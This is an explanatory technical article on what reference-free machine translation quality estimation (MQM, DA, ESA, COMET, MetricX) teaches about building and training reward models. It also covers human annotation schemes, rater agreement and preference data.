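# Lessons from reference-free translation quality estimation for building reward models

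## Quality estimation and reward models in brief

Quality estimation (QE) is the task of predicting how good a machine translation is from the source text and the translation, with no human translation to compare it against. A reward model similarly scores a language model's answers. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, which should be higher for answers people would like better. Developers use this number to choose among answers or to train the language model that produces them.

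Quality estimation models and reward models both imitate human judgment when no correct answer is available. Translation researchers have worked on this problem since the early 2000s, longer than the builders of reward models for text. They have collected large sets of human ratings, trained models on them and recorded many ways the models fail. Which of their findings also hold for reward models, and for general language models prompted to act as judges?

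### Scoring a translation

The Italian sentence "Non parliamo italiano" means "We don't speak Italian". *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an example, with the faulty translation "I don't speak Spanish!", which gets both the speaker and the language wrong. Suppose another program translated the sentence as "None of us speaks Italian." This is slightly free but keeps the meaning.

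A segment is a unit of text to translate and score, usually a sentence or a paragraph, such as the Italian sentence here. A system is a translation model or service whose outputs researchers compare with those of others. A reference is a human translation of the source used as a standard of comparison. A metric is any automatic scorer of translations, whether or not it uses a reference.

BLEU (2002), the best-known reference-based metric, measures how many of a translation's words and short word sequences also occur in the reference, and lowers the score of translations that are too short. If the reference is "We don't speak Italian.", the faulty translation shares two of its four words with it ("don't" and "speak"), while the correct one shares only "Italian", one word in five. Counting shared words therefore gives the faulty translation the higher score. *BLEURT* (Sellam, Das and Parikh,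 2020) describes this as the general fault of overlap metrics, which respond only to word choice and so cannot give proper credit to a good translation that differs from the reference in wording or syntax.

A QE model receives only the Italian sentence and one English sentence. It has no reference, so any information about what "parliamo" means has to come from its training. It usually outputs a single number. Lavie and colleagues give 25% as an example score for "I don't speak Spanish!", and a good QE model would score "None of us speaks Italian." near the top of the scale.

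A human judge who knows both languages can rate a translation from the same two texts. For most language pairs in the 2025 evaluation that Lavie and colleagues report, annotators set a slider between 0% and 100%, guided by definitions of 0% as "broken", 33% as "flawed", 66% as "good" and 100% as "perfect". Other annotation schemes calculate the score from the errors that people mark. Researchers train automatic scorers on such human ratings and also test the scorers against them.

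| Scorer | Input | "I don't speak Spanish!" | "None of us speaks Italian." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap metric | translation and reference | 2 of 4 words shared | 1 of 5 words shared |
| Good QE model | source and translation | low score | high score |
| Bilingual human judge | source and translation | low score | high score |

Many modern metrics fall between the first two rows. COMET-22, a neural network trained on human ratings, takes the source, the translation and the reference as input. COMETKiwi, a related model trained on the same ratings, takes only the source and the translation. A QE model of this type is close to a reference-based metric with one input removed.

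### Scoring an answer

A language model might be given the prompt "Write a short message turning down a friend's wedding invitation." One answer is "Can't make it. Have fun." Another is "I'm so sorry to miss your wedding, but I'll be abroad that week. Let me take you both to dinner when I'm back." A reference would help very little in judging them, because there are many good messages that share almost no words with one another.

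The reward model takes the prompt with one answer at a time and returns one number for each. Say that it returns −0.3 for the curt message and 1.2 for the warm one. Neither number means much alone. The difference between them does, by way of the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of paired comparisons:

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

r(a) and r(b) are the scores of answers a and b, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When the warm message scores 1.5 higher, the predicted probability that a person prefers it is 0.82. Equal scores give 0.5, and adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts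 how likely one is to beat the other.

To fit such a model, developers need people's choices between answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, had labelers rank between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so each prompt gave between 6 and 36 comparisons. For a prompt x with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the training loss is

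−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The loss is about 0.2 if the preferred answer scores 1.5 points higher than the rejected one, and about 1.7 if it scores 1.5 points lower. Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss, which pushes the scores of preferred answers above those of rejected ones. But people disagree about many of the pairs. The labelers who produced the training data for Ouyang and colleagues agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so some of what the model has to fit is noise. Christiano and colleagues allowed for mistakes in their formula by assuming a 10% chance that the human answers at random.

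Translation scorers more often learn from absolute ratings. BLEURT, the metric of Sellam and colleagues, compares a sentence with a reference and is trained to minimise the squared difference between its predicted rating and the human one. When a scorer is trained on a fixed scale, its predictions can be read on that scale, so a 66 on the slider described above means a good translation, while a reward of 1.2 learned from comparisons has no such meaning. Christiano and colleagues still chose comparisons, because in some domains people found them easier to give than absolute scores and they were just as useful for learning preferences.

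A third kind of scorer, the LLM judge, is a general large language model (LLM) given written instructions to score an output or pick the better of two. It can judge translations as well as wedding messages and needs no special training on ratings, but its judgments can depend on how the instructions are worded.

### How developers use the score

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n. A developer samples n answers to the same prompt, scores each one and keeps the highest-scoring answer. This leaves the language model unchanged but requires enough computation to generate and score n answers. Translation researchers call the same procedure QE reranking when a QE model does the scoring. An early related method chose among the outputs of different translation systems. *Estimating machine translation quality* (Specia, 2012) reports an experiment with four systems in which the translation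 with the highest QE score was the best of the four 77% of the time. Always using the best single system gave the best translation only 54% of the time.

In reinforcement learning the score changes the model. The policy is the model under training, the one that produces the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, a language model that they had first fine-tuned on answers written by people. They then repeated a short cycle:

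1. The policy receives a prompt and generates an answer.
2. The reward model scores the answer.
3. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

The prompts for this stage needed no human labels because the reward model replaced the labelers. Ouyang and colleagues also subtracted a penalty from the reward when the policy's word probabilities moved away from those of the starting model. The penalty was meant to limit overoptimization, which means pushing the score up until true quality levels off or falls. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) covers the use of reward models in reinforcement learning, and also to select training data and to select among answers when responding.

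All of these uses tend to favor outputs that the scorer overrates. Suppose a QE model sometimes overrates fluent translations that leave out a clause. This mistake will seldom matter when there are two candidates, but among a thousand, at least one probably leaves out a clause, and it may well get the highest score. The general danger is known as Goodhart's law: once people make a measure their target, it stops being a good measure.

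### How the two fields developed

QE was first called confidence estimation. Ueffing and Ney (2007), in *Word-Level Confidence Estimation for Machine Translation*, trace its start in statistical translation to a 2003 paper by Simona Gandrabur and George Foster. Gandrabur and Foster's program suggested the next few words while a translator typed, and a neural network estimated the probability that the suggestion was right. The idea came from speech recognition, where confidence scores were already common. A summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University in 2003 moved the focus from single words to whole sentences.

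This first wave had little practical effect. Specia says this was because researchers were trying to predict automatic scores such as BLEU, which are hard to interpret, and because translations were then so poor that a program that always predicted "bad" was hard to beat. One result from the period is still relevant to collecting training data. In 2004 Chris Quirk found that a model trained on 350 sentences with human labels outperformed models trained on a larger set with automatic labels. Specia, Cancedda and colleagues questioned how far this result would generalise in *Estimating the Sentence-Level Quality of Machine Translation Systems* (2009), because the sentences all came from one translation system and one language pair.

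Interest in QE returned around 2008, when systems had improved and translation companies had begun to use them. Specia and colleagues replaced the labels "good" and "bad" with continuous scores. They predicted, among other things, post-editing time, which is the time a professional translator needs to correct a machine translation. Their models were crude by later standards, with a typical error of about 1.1 points on a five-point adequacy scale, but translation companies could act on a prediction of editing effort. In a later test that Specia describes, translators working from French into English handled 1.09 words per second on sentences that a QE model had marked as easy to fix, compared with 0.75 on randomly selected sentences.

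QE got a common test in 2012 at WMT, then a workshop and now the yearly Conference on Machine Translation. WMT runs shared tasks in which teams submit systems or metrics for evaluation on the same data. Callison-Burch, Koehn and colleagues (2012) report in *Findings of the 2012 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation* that 11 teams entered the first QE task. Its data were English–Spanish news sentences that three professional translators had rated for editing effort from 1 to 5. In 2013, WMT replaced these ratings with an edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns the machine translation into its corrected version, scaled from 0 to 1.

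A separate WMT task tested metrics that could use a reference translation. *Results of the WMT18 Metrics Shared Task* (Ma, 2018) reports their agreement with human judges at two levels. System-level agreement measures whether a metric's scores rank whole systems as people do. Segment-level agreement measures how often the metric and the judges agree on which of several translations of a sentence is better.

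Neural metrics trained on human ratings, or built on neural representations of text, largely dominated the metrics task in 2018 and 2019. On the 2017 test data for translation into English, sentence-level scores from BLEURT, a metric introduced in 2020, had an average correlation of 0.82 with human ratings, compared with 0.48 for sentence-level BLEU. Sellam and colleagues also described a weakness of learned metrics that will be familiar to builders of reward models. Systems improve from year to year, so a metric trained on ratings from 2015 may be unable to tell the best systems of 2019 apart.

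By 2025 the two WMT tasks had so much in common that the organisers merged them. Lavie and colleagues use one term, "auto-rater", for metrics, QE models and LLM judges, and they tested 48 auto-raters. Fourteen of the 16 language pairs had references. WMT (2026) kept the merged task, with 21 language pairs and references as an optional input, and added a yes-or-no task of judging whether a segment is free of errors.

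Christiano and colleagues set up the modern form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in 2017, for Atari games and simulated robots. People compared pairs of one- or two-second video clips and chose the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the policy trained on its predictions. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip without a hand-written reward function. Other researchers applied the method to text, notably to summaries in 2020, and Ouyang and colleagues extended it to a broad range of instructions in 2022. Their labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

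The two lines of work have overlapped. Translation researchers were already using BLEU and similar metrics as rewards in 2016, and Ouyang and colleagues cite earlier experiments with human feedback in translation. But *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025), which argues that metrics and reward models do the same job, finds that papers in one field seldom cite the other. The paper also notes that the two differ in scope. A metric usually covers one task and a few aspects of quality, while a reward model may have to score a poem, a piece of code and the refusal of a dangerous request on the same scale.

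## How people judge translations

QE models learn from human ratings, so faults in the ratings carry over into the models. Rating schemes have changed several times since the 1960s. Some no longer distinguished between good systems, and others were too expensive.

### Scales and rankings

In 1966 the ALPAC report, a review of machine translation for the US government, described how to rate translations for intelligibility and fidelity. By the first WMT evaluation in 2006, these criteria had become fluency (how grammatical and natural the text is) and adequacy (how much of the source's meaning it keeps). Participants in the evaluation rated both on five-point scales, as Freitag, Foster and colleagues recount in *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021).

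WMT switched to rankings in 2008. Judges put two or more translations of the same sentence in order. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking took less effort than the two scales and that judges agreed with each other more often.

A ranking doesn't show whether the best translation is any good, or how far ahead of the others it is. It can also be unfair when there are too many systems to show at once, because a system that happens to appear beside strong competitors loses more often than it should. Comparing every pair of systems equally often avoids this but requires many more judgments. A statistical model can instead correct the results afterwards, but as Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Contrastive ESA*, the resulting scores are harder to interpret than a plain average.

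### Direct assessment

Direct assessment (DA) became WMT's official scheme in 2017. Raters see one translation at a time and score it from 0 to 100. Earlier experiments had suggested that people rate more consistently on a continuous scale than on a five-point one. Other work had found that fluency ratings closely followed adequacy ratings, so WMT asked mainly about adequacy.

Some raters are stricter than others, and some use only a small part of the scale. WMT corrects for both by standardizing the scores of each annotator:

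z = (x − μ_a) / σ_a

Here x is the raw score, and μ_a and σ_a are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores that annotator a gave. A z-score of 1 means the raw score is one standard deviation above that annotator's average. A system's score is the average over its segments.

Standardizing the scores can change the ranking considerably. In WMT's 2020 ratings for Chinese–English, DeepMind's system came first on raw scores and sixth after standardization, while VolcTrans rose from fifth to first. The raw averages of the eight machine systems differed by only about 1.5 points, so small corrections could reorder them. Standardization also assumes that all annotators saw translations of similar quality. If one annotator received mostly good translations, it removes a real difference in quality.

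Individual DA scores also vary so much that an evaluation needs many of them, and a bare number does not show what was wrong with the translation. Kocmi and colleagues describe DA as favouring fluency over adequacy, even though raters are mainly meant to judge meaning. In 2022 WMT described the points on the scale more fully, which improved agreement. But the 2023 DA ratings for English–German still placed the human translation in the second group of systems, while error annotation by experts put it clearly first.

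### Multidimensional Quality Metrics

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) came out of two EU projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. Instead of giving an overall score, the annotator highlights each error and assigns it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A formula then calculates the score. Freitag and colleagues adapted the framework for general machine translation, and theirs became the usual version at WMT:

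| Error | Penalty points |
|---|---|
| Major error | 5 |
| Minor error | 1 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Neutral remark (the annotator's personal preference) | 0 |
| Non-translation (the whole segment is too garbled to list its errors) | 25 |

A major error may confuse or mislead the reader because it changes the meaning or appears in a prominent place. A minor error is noticeable but doesn't confuse or mislead. Minor punctuation errors get a special low weight because mistakes like the wrong style of quotation mark are trivial and easy for a program to fix. But a missing comma in "Let's eat, grandma" changes the meaning, so it adds the full 5 points of a major error. Annotators mark at most five errors in a segment, so scores run from 0 (perfect) to 25. WMT often reports them with a minus sign, so that higher is better.

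Freitag and colleagues chose the weight of 5 for major errors by trying weights from 1 to 10 and keeping the one that best combined stable system rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They did not measure how much the errors harm readers. In a medical leaflet, a wrong number might well deserve more than five times the penalty of a clumsy phrase.

### Two translations under three schemes

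Take the Italian sentence "La riunione è giovedì, quindi abbiamo ancora tempo", which means "The meeting is on Thursday, so we still have time." One system produces A and another produces B:

- A: "The meeting is on Tuesday, so we still have time."
- B: "The meeting is at Thursday, so we have still time."

Translation A reads perfectly but gives the wrong day, while translation B is clumsy but correct. Two DA raters could score them very differently. Rater 1 is lenient, with an average score of 80 and a standard deviation of 10, and doesn't notice that the day is wrong. This rater gives A 85 and B 70, which standardize to 0.5 and −1.0. Rater 2 is strict, with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, and notices the error. This rater gives A 40 and B 60, which standardize to −0.5 and 0.5. If asked for a preference, Rater 1 would choose A and Rater 2 would choose B. A careful MQM annotator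 would mark one major error in A and two minor errors in B.

| Scheme | A (wrong day) | B (clumsy) | Better translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA, raw average | 62.5 | 65 | B |
| DA, standardized average | 0.00 | −0.25 | A |
| MQM penalty | 5 | 2 | B |
| Pairwise preference | 1 vote | 1 vote | tie |

Standardization reverses the DA result because Rater 1 uses a narrow range. The 15 points between Rater 1's scores are 1.5 standard deviations, while the 20 points between Rater 2's are only 1. The MQM result depends on the weights. If a major error counted as 1 penalty point, A would win with 1 point against 2. The result also depends on the annotator, since anyone who overlooks the wrong day will give A a perfect 0. The advantage of MQM is that a second person can look at the marks and see why A lost, whereas a preference for A doesn't show whether the rater noticed the wrong day and didn't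 mind, or never checked.

### Professionals against crowd workers

Freitag and colleagues used MQM to check the results of WMT's 2020 evaluation. They took 1,418 English–German and 2,000 Chinese–English segments and ten translations of each. Three of the ten English–German translations were human, and so were two of the Chinese–English ones. They then compared the original WMT scores with three new sets of judgments:

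| Judgments | Judges | Scale | Ratings per translated segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT, English–German | 100 researchers and translators | 0–100 | 0.47 |
| WMT, Chinese–English | 115 crowd workers | 0–100 | 0.86 |
| Crowd scores | 276 crowd workers (German), 70 (Chinese) | 0–6 | 1 |
| Professional scores | 6 professional translators per language pair | 0–6 | 3 |
| MQM | 6 other professional translators per language pair | error points | 3 |

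All the new judges could read the whole document around each segment. The results differed most for the human translations, which ranked as follows among the ten:

| Human translation | WMT | Crowd scores | Professional scores | MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| German, A | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| German, P | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Chinese–English, A | not rated | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Chinese–English, B | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |

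Under MQM, the gap between human and machine translations was wide. The weakest human translation into German had 1.41 penalty points per segment, compared with 2.02 for the best machine system. For Chinese–English, the figures were 3.62 and 5.03. Some machine systems also changed rank considerably, with DiDi's Chinese–English system falling from second place to ninth.

Linguists produced Translation P by paraphrasing an existing translation as freely as they could, with synonyms and different sentence structures. WMT's judges ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that less expert judges prefer literal translations, which are easy to check against the source, while professionals could see that the free version was correct.

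For ranking systems, using professional translators mattered more than marking errors. Translators who gave simple scores from 0 to 6 ranked the systems almost exactly as the MQM annotators did, although the two groups had no members in common. The two kinds of judgment agreed much less on individual segments, with a Kendall correlation of about 0.5 (1 means two orderings are identical, and −1 means one reverses the other). The use of crowd workers does not fully explain why the WMT scores did poorly, because the German judges included translators and the Chinese–English judges compared each output with a human reference instead of the source.

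The study also tested the automatic metrics that teams had submitted to WMT that year. Their system rankings correlated with MQM at 0.64 on average for English–German and 0.44 for Chinese–English. Almost every metric agreed with MQM better than WMT's own human scores did, so the organisers had been grading metrics against human scores that were less accurate than most of the metrics. But when Freitag and colleagues added the human translations to the systems for ranking, the average correlations fell to 0.12 and 0.16. The metrics could order the machine systems but did not rank the human translations above them all, even though the human translations were better.

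Earlier studies had supported the use of crowd ratings, but Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020) note in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* that those studies used older and worse translation systems. Almost anyone can see that a garbled sentence is bad, but as systems improve, the remaining errors are ones that only a careful bilingual reader will find.

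*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (Popov, Negodin and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of WMT's 2024 English–Russian evaluation with the same rating scheme but different annotators, who were in-house evaluators who had passed a test of advanced English. They marked 3.34 errors per segment, compared with 0.65 in the original evaluation, and took a median of about two and a half minutes per segment, compared with 34 seconds. Their scores divided eight translations into six significantly different groups, compared with two for the original scores. Popov and colleagues had also added Russian examples to the guidelines, so the annotators were not the only change, and marking more errors does not necessarily mean marking them more accurately. Still, a fivefold difference under one scheme is larger than most differences between schemes.

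Human translations no longer win as clearly as they did in 2020. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* that human translations were in the top group for only six of 15 language pairs. In the study by Popov and colleagues, 13 professional translators found that the best systems may have passed the human translation in accuracy while remaining behind it in fluency, a difference that a single overall score would hide.

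### The cost of MQM and the need for an agreed list

According to the MQM guidelines, annotation costs about one US dollar per segment with three annotators, though the cost varies widely. Freitag and colleagues calculated that a ranking needs 951 ratings per system for English–German and 3,720 for Chinese–English to have an expected correlation of 0.9 with the ranking from their full data. At the guideline price of three ratings per dollar, these would cost roughly $320 and $1,240 per system. Kocmi and colleagues estimate that an MQM annotation can cost up to ten times as much as a DA score, because the work is slow and trained experts may charge twice the usual rate. For many smaller languages, there are no trained experts to hire.

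MQM also works only if annotators share a list of errors and the rules for counting them. The score is a sum, so any disagreement about what counts as one error affects it. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of "I've entered the burrata dimension", which a system translated into German with the verb for entering data into a computer. The mistake affects two German words, and the annotator marked both. Another annotator might have marked a single error, halving the penalty. Freitag and colleagues' instructions cover some of these cases. For example, if several errors overlap in one stretch of text, the annotator marks only the most severe.

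A list of error categories can be poor even when people agree on it. Popov and colleagues count 36 subcategories in the core version of MQM and about 200 in the full one. Some overlap, such as "Date format" and "Date/time", but none covers tautologies, a common fault in Russian and French. They replaced the list with ten main categories and increased the number of severity levels from two to five.

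### Error Span Annotation

Kocmi and colleagues went further and removed the categories. In their scheme, Error Span Annotation (ESA), the annotator highlights every error as minor or major, using a special tag for missing text, and then gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first lets the annotator take them into account when scoring, which is meant to make the score more reliable than a DA score.

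The final score also avoids a problem with adding up errors. If a translation with two major errors is written out twice in a row, the MQM penalty doubles from 10 to 20, although the quality has not changed. The problem matters more now that WMT evaluates paragraphs and documents instead of sentences.

Kocmi and colleagues tested ESA on 13 English–German translations from WMT's 2023 evaluation. They hired bilingual speakers and translators for ESA and experienced MQM annotators for a new round of MQM. ESA and the new MQM round each ranked 94.9% of system pairs the same way as the original MQM annotation. ESA typically took 34 seconds per segment, compared with 49 for MQM. The scores that ESA annotators gave directly also matched the original MQM results better than scores calculated from their error marks did. Marking errors seems to be useful mainly because it makes annotators look carefully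 at the translation.

### Contrastive ESA

ESA still shows one translation at a time, so annotators may give different scores to translations of similar quality. Zouhar and colleagues developed contrastive ESA, which brings back the side-by-side display of the old rankings and keeps the absolute scores. The annotator sees several translations of the same document, marks the errors in each and scores it in steps of five points. The guidelines describe five score bands. For example, a translation in the 65–80 band needs light proofreading, and one in the 25–40 band needs a major rewrite.

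The researchers tested the display on ten English–Japanese translations, one of them human. When annotators saw three translations at once instead of one, the average time per segment fell 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Differences between annotators also shrank. A fourth translation brought no further improvement. Annotators marked 1.5 errors per segment with three translations on the screen and 1.9 with one, which doesn't clearly support the argument that an error in one translation would draw attention to the same error in another.

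Comparison could also bias the scores, because a decent translation might look worse beside an excellent one. Zouhar and colleagues found this effect, but it averaged only around half a point out of 100, and showing the systems in random combinations spreads it evenly. The ranking stayed much the same, although the human translation rose from fifth place to third.

WMT (2026) adopted contrastive evaluation for its 2026 campaign so that people could judge every submitted system, instead of using automatic scores to remove the weak ones first. WMT also uses the contrastive scores to rank automatic scorers. According to *In the Blind* (2026), the resulting data set contains 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems, and annotators called 49.1% of the errors major.

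### How far annotators agree

Agreement is low under all these schemes, even among professionals. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, compared three independent rounds of MQM annotation from WMT's 2023 data using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha for the MQM scores was well below 0.667, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The table lists figures from several studies, but only rows with the same measure are comparable.

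| Scheme | Source | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | Almaghout and colleagues | overlap of error marks (F1, where 1 is best) | 0.51 |
| MQM | Kocmi and colleagues | Pearson correlation of scores | 0.28 |
| ESA | Kocmi and colleagues | Pearson correlation of scores | 0.48 |
| Contrastive ESA, one translation shown | Zouhar and colleagues | average difference, out of 100 | 20.0 |
| Contrastive ESA, three shown | Zouhar and colleagues | average difference, out of 100 | 17.0 |

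ESA's advantage over MQM in the table is partly due to how agreement was measured. Both groups of ESA annotators used the same software. The MQM figure compares the new annotators, who marked 0.53 errors per segment, with the original ones, who used different software and marked 3.37. Kocmi and colleagues had no second set of DA scores, so they could not calculate agreement for DA.

People agree more about serious errors than about small ones. In the data of Almaghout and colleagues, the overlap was 0.45 for major errors and 0.33 for minor ones. By category, it was 0.37 for mistranslations, 0.19 for awkward style and 0.07 for terms that don't suit the context. Annotators are also inconsistent with themselves. When Kocmi and colleagues asked MQM annotators to repeat their work after two months, only 29% of the errors overlapped with one that the same person had marked before, and only 8% also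 matched in severity and subcategory. Strong systems now differ mostly in minor errors, so their ranking increasingly depends on the least reliable part of the annotation.

WMT has changed its quality control in response. Organisers used to hide attention checks among the segments by replacing part of a translation with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." An annotator who doesn't score the damaged version lower is probably not reading. But someone can pass this test and still miss every subtle error, and the organisers of WMT25 dropped it as costly and unreliable. Instead, they gave all annotators for a language pair the same set of translations as a control task, which shows how strict and consistent each annotator is. They also collected two judgments of every translation under ESA. Lavie and colleagues could then treat one judgment as a metric's score and measure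 how well it predicted the other, which gives a human standard for the automatic scorers.

Agreement on the control tasks ranged from a correlation of 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic. It was only 0.23 for Chinese and 0.28 for Japanese, although those annotators were professional translators or linguists. Part of the explanation may be that the translations into both languages contained few major errors. When quality varies little, the correlation is low even if the annotators differ by only a few points. High agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because three annotators who all ignore style will still agree very well. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the annotators' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted agreement.

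Double annotation is expensive, and the 2026 campaign used much less of it. According to *In the Blind*, only 19.2% of the segment-system pairs in the campaign's data have more than one judgment.

### Preference data for reward models

Labelers who compare answers for a reward model agree to about the same modest degree. Ouyang and colleagues' labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, but two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. The agreement beyond chance is therefore (0.726 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or 0.45 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

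*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reported that labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more than the 73% agreement among researchers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reported only about 63% agreement between labelers and researchers, or 0.26 after correcting for chance. The second project gave its crowd workers little detailed instruction and had them judge open-ended conversations, which are harder to compare than summaries.

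Random disagreement averages out over enough comparisons, but a shared preference for the wrong thing doesn't, which makes it the harder problem. If most labelers are like Rater 1 in the example above, the reward model will learn to give a higher score to the fluent sentence with the wrong day, and more data will only reinforce that error. Popov and colleagues describe a general pattern in which annotators look for shortcuts and often attend to surface properties instead of those that take more analysis.

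Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested for such a bias in preference data in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023). They had language models write answers in more and less assertive styles and asked crowd workers to mark the errors. The workers reported fewer factual errors in assertive answers than the true error rate justified. Overall preference scores also gave too little weight to factual accuracy. The parallel with translation isn't exact, because the crowd workers in Freitag and colleagues' study favored literal translations, which are often less fluent. But in both cases people seem to have rewarded what was easy to judge. Error marking can be biased too, since assertive wording misled people even when their task was to find mistakes.

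### Rubrics and error-level feedback

Builders of reward models have also begun to collect more detailed judgments. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark parts of an answer that were false, irrelevant or incomplete. They trained a separate reward model for each type of error and rewarded the policy after each segment of text instead of once at the end. This resembles MQM with a very short list of error categories.

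A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer, usually with points for each. *HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tests medical answers against criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 conversations. A criterion might add points for advising an ambulance or deduct them for a wrong dose. Each is worth between −10 and 10 points, and an answer's score is its total divided by the maximum possible. As with MQM, a reader can see where a low score came from.

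MQM applies one list of errors to every translation, whereas rubrics like those in HealthBench require experts to write a new list for each conversation. Anything the experts forget to include doesn't affect the answer's score. Many open-ended tasks have no agreed list of errors to use instead.

With ESA, translation researchers dropped the error categories and still ranked systems as well as before. This suggests a cheaper option for preference data, in which labelers would highlight what is wrong in each answer, grade each error as minor or major, and only then score both answers. They are already used to seeing answers side by side. Zouhar and colleagues observe that comparison dominates outside translation because those fields have no established way to give absolute scores. With contrastive ESA, each pair would produce a preference and also show whether the better answer was good. It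 is harder to predict whether highlighting would make labelers check facts more carefully, because translation annotators have the source text on the screen, while a labeler who wants to verify a claim about history has to look it up.

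## How reference-free scoring models are built

The earliest QE models used a short list of measurements, later ones take the text itself as input, and some of the newest also describe the errors in words. Depending on the model, the training signal is how much a translation was edited, its rating, the errors marked in it, or a choice between two translations.

### Regression on editing effort

The edit distance that WMT adopted for its QE task in 2013 is HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate:

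HTER = (insertions + deletions + substitutions + shifts) / words in the corrected translation

A shift moves a word or phrase to another place and counts as one edit. In the first translation of the Italian sentence about Thursday's meeting, "The meeting is at Thursday, so we have still time", an editor replaces "at" and moves "still". Two edits in ten words give an HTER of 0.2. The fluent translation with "Tuesday" needs only one word replaced, so its HTER is 0.1 and it counts as the better translation. HTER measures the work of correcting a translation, which can be small even when the error is serious.

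The first models for predicting such labels used features calculated by a program, such as the length of the source, how common its words were, and how probable the translation was according to a language model, and never compared the two sentences directly. A regression algorithm, often a support vector machine, learned to combine the features into a prediction ŷ of the true value y. The usual loss for a support vector machine, max(0, |ŷ − y| − ε), is zero for errors smaller than a tolerance ε. Replacing "Thursday" with "Tuesday" changes hardly any of these features, so these models were unlikely to detect the wrong day.

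### Encoder regression

COMET-QE and COMETKiwi replaced the features with an encoder, a neural network that converts text into a vector (a list of numbers) for each token (a word or part of a word). The encoder is usually XLM-R, which has already been trained on text in about 100 languages, so it can relate "giovedì" to "Thursday" before it is trained on any ratings.

COMET-QE encodes the source and the translation separately and condenses each into one vector. A small network receives the two vectors, their difference and their product, and outputs the score. COMETKiwi instead feeds both texts to the encoder together, which lets it relate each word of the translation to each word of the source. Both models learn by minimising the squared error between the predicted score M(s, t) and the human rating h:

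L = average of (M(s, t) − h)²

COMETKiwi can also learn from labels on single words. *Alleviating Distribution Shift in Synthetic Data for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (Geng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design. One linear layer calculates the score from the average of the translation's token vectors, and another labels each word OK or BAD. The loss for the word labels is cross-entropy, which is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Training minimises this loss together with the loss for the score.

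These models need a lot of ratings. The 2023 version of COMETKiwi was trained on more than 940,000 examples in 38 language pairs, according to *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Sindhujan, Koushik and colleagues, 2026).

### MetricX-25 and its two training stages

Google's MetricX-25 is also a regression model, but a much larger one. In *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) converted Gemma 3, an open-weight language model with 12 billion parameters, into an encoder and added a regression head, a final layer that outputs one number. The input names the two languages and contains the source, the translation and any available reference. It ends with the type of score wanted, "MQM" or "ESA".

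The researchers had many DA ratings, mostly from non-experts, for nearly 50 language pairs. They had MQM scores from professional translators for only seven. They used the two kinds of label in two stages:

1. The model first learns from standardized DA ratings.
2. It then learns from an equal mixture of DA and MQM scores. This time the DA ratings are unstandardized and converted to the MQM range. They carry the label "ESA", because DA and ESA use the same 0–100 scale.

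Both stages include some synthetic bad translations, such as fluent sentences unrelated to the source. Juraska and colleagues compared this approach with simpler ones, using versions of the model that take a reference translation as input. The figures below show percentage agreement with human judgments from 2024.

| Training data | Individual translations, English–German (MQM) | Ranking of systems, nine language pairs (ESA) |
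|---|---|---|
| DA only | 50.4 | 87.7 |
| MQM only | 54.7 | 86.5 |
| DA and MQM mixed, one stage | 54.7 | 87.8 |
| DA, then MQM | 55.4 | 85.7 |
| DA, then DA and MQM mixed | 55.7 | 87.1 |

Using MQM alone in the second stage gave the worst ranking of systems on the ESA data, and keeping DA ratings in that stage recovered most of the loss. The researchers ran each recipe only once, so differences of a few tenths may be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that reward models trained first on many crowd comparisons and then on a few expert ones could, as a precaution, keep some of the crowd data in the second stage, with a label in the input showing each judgment's source.

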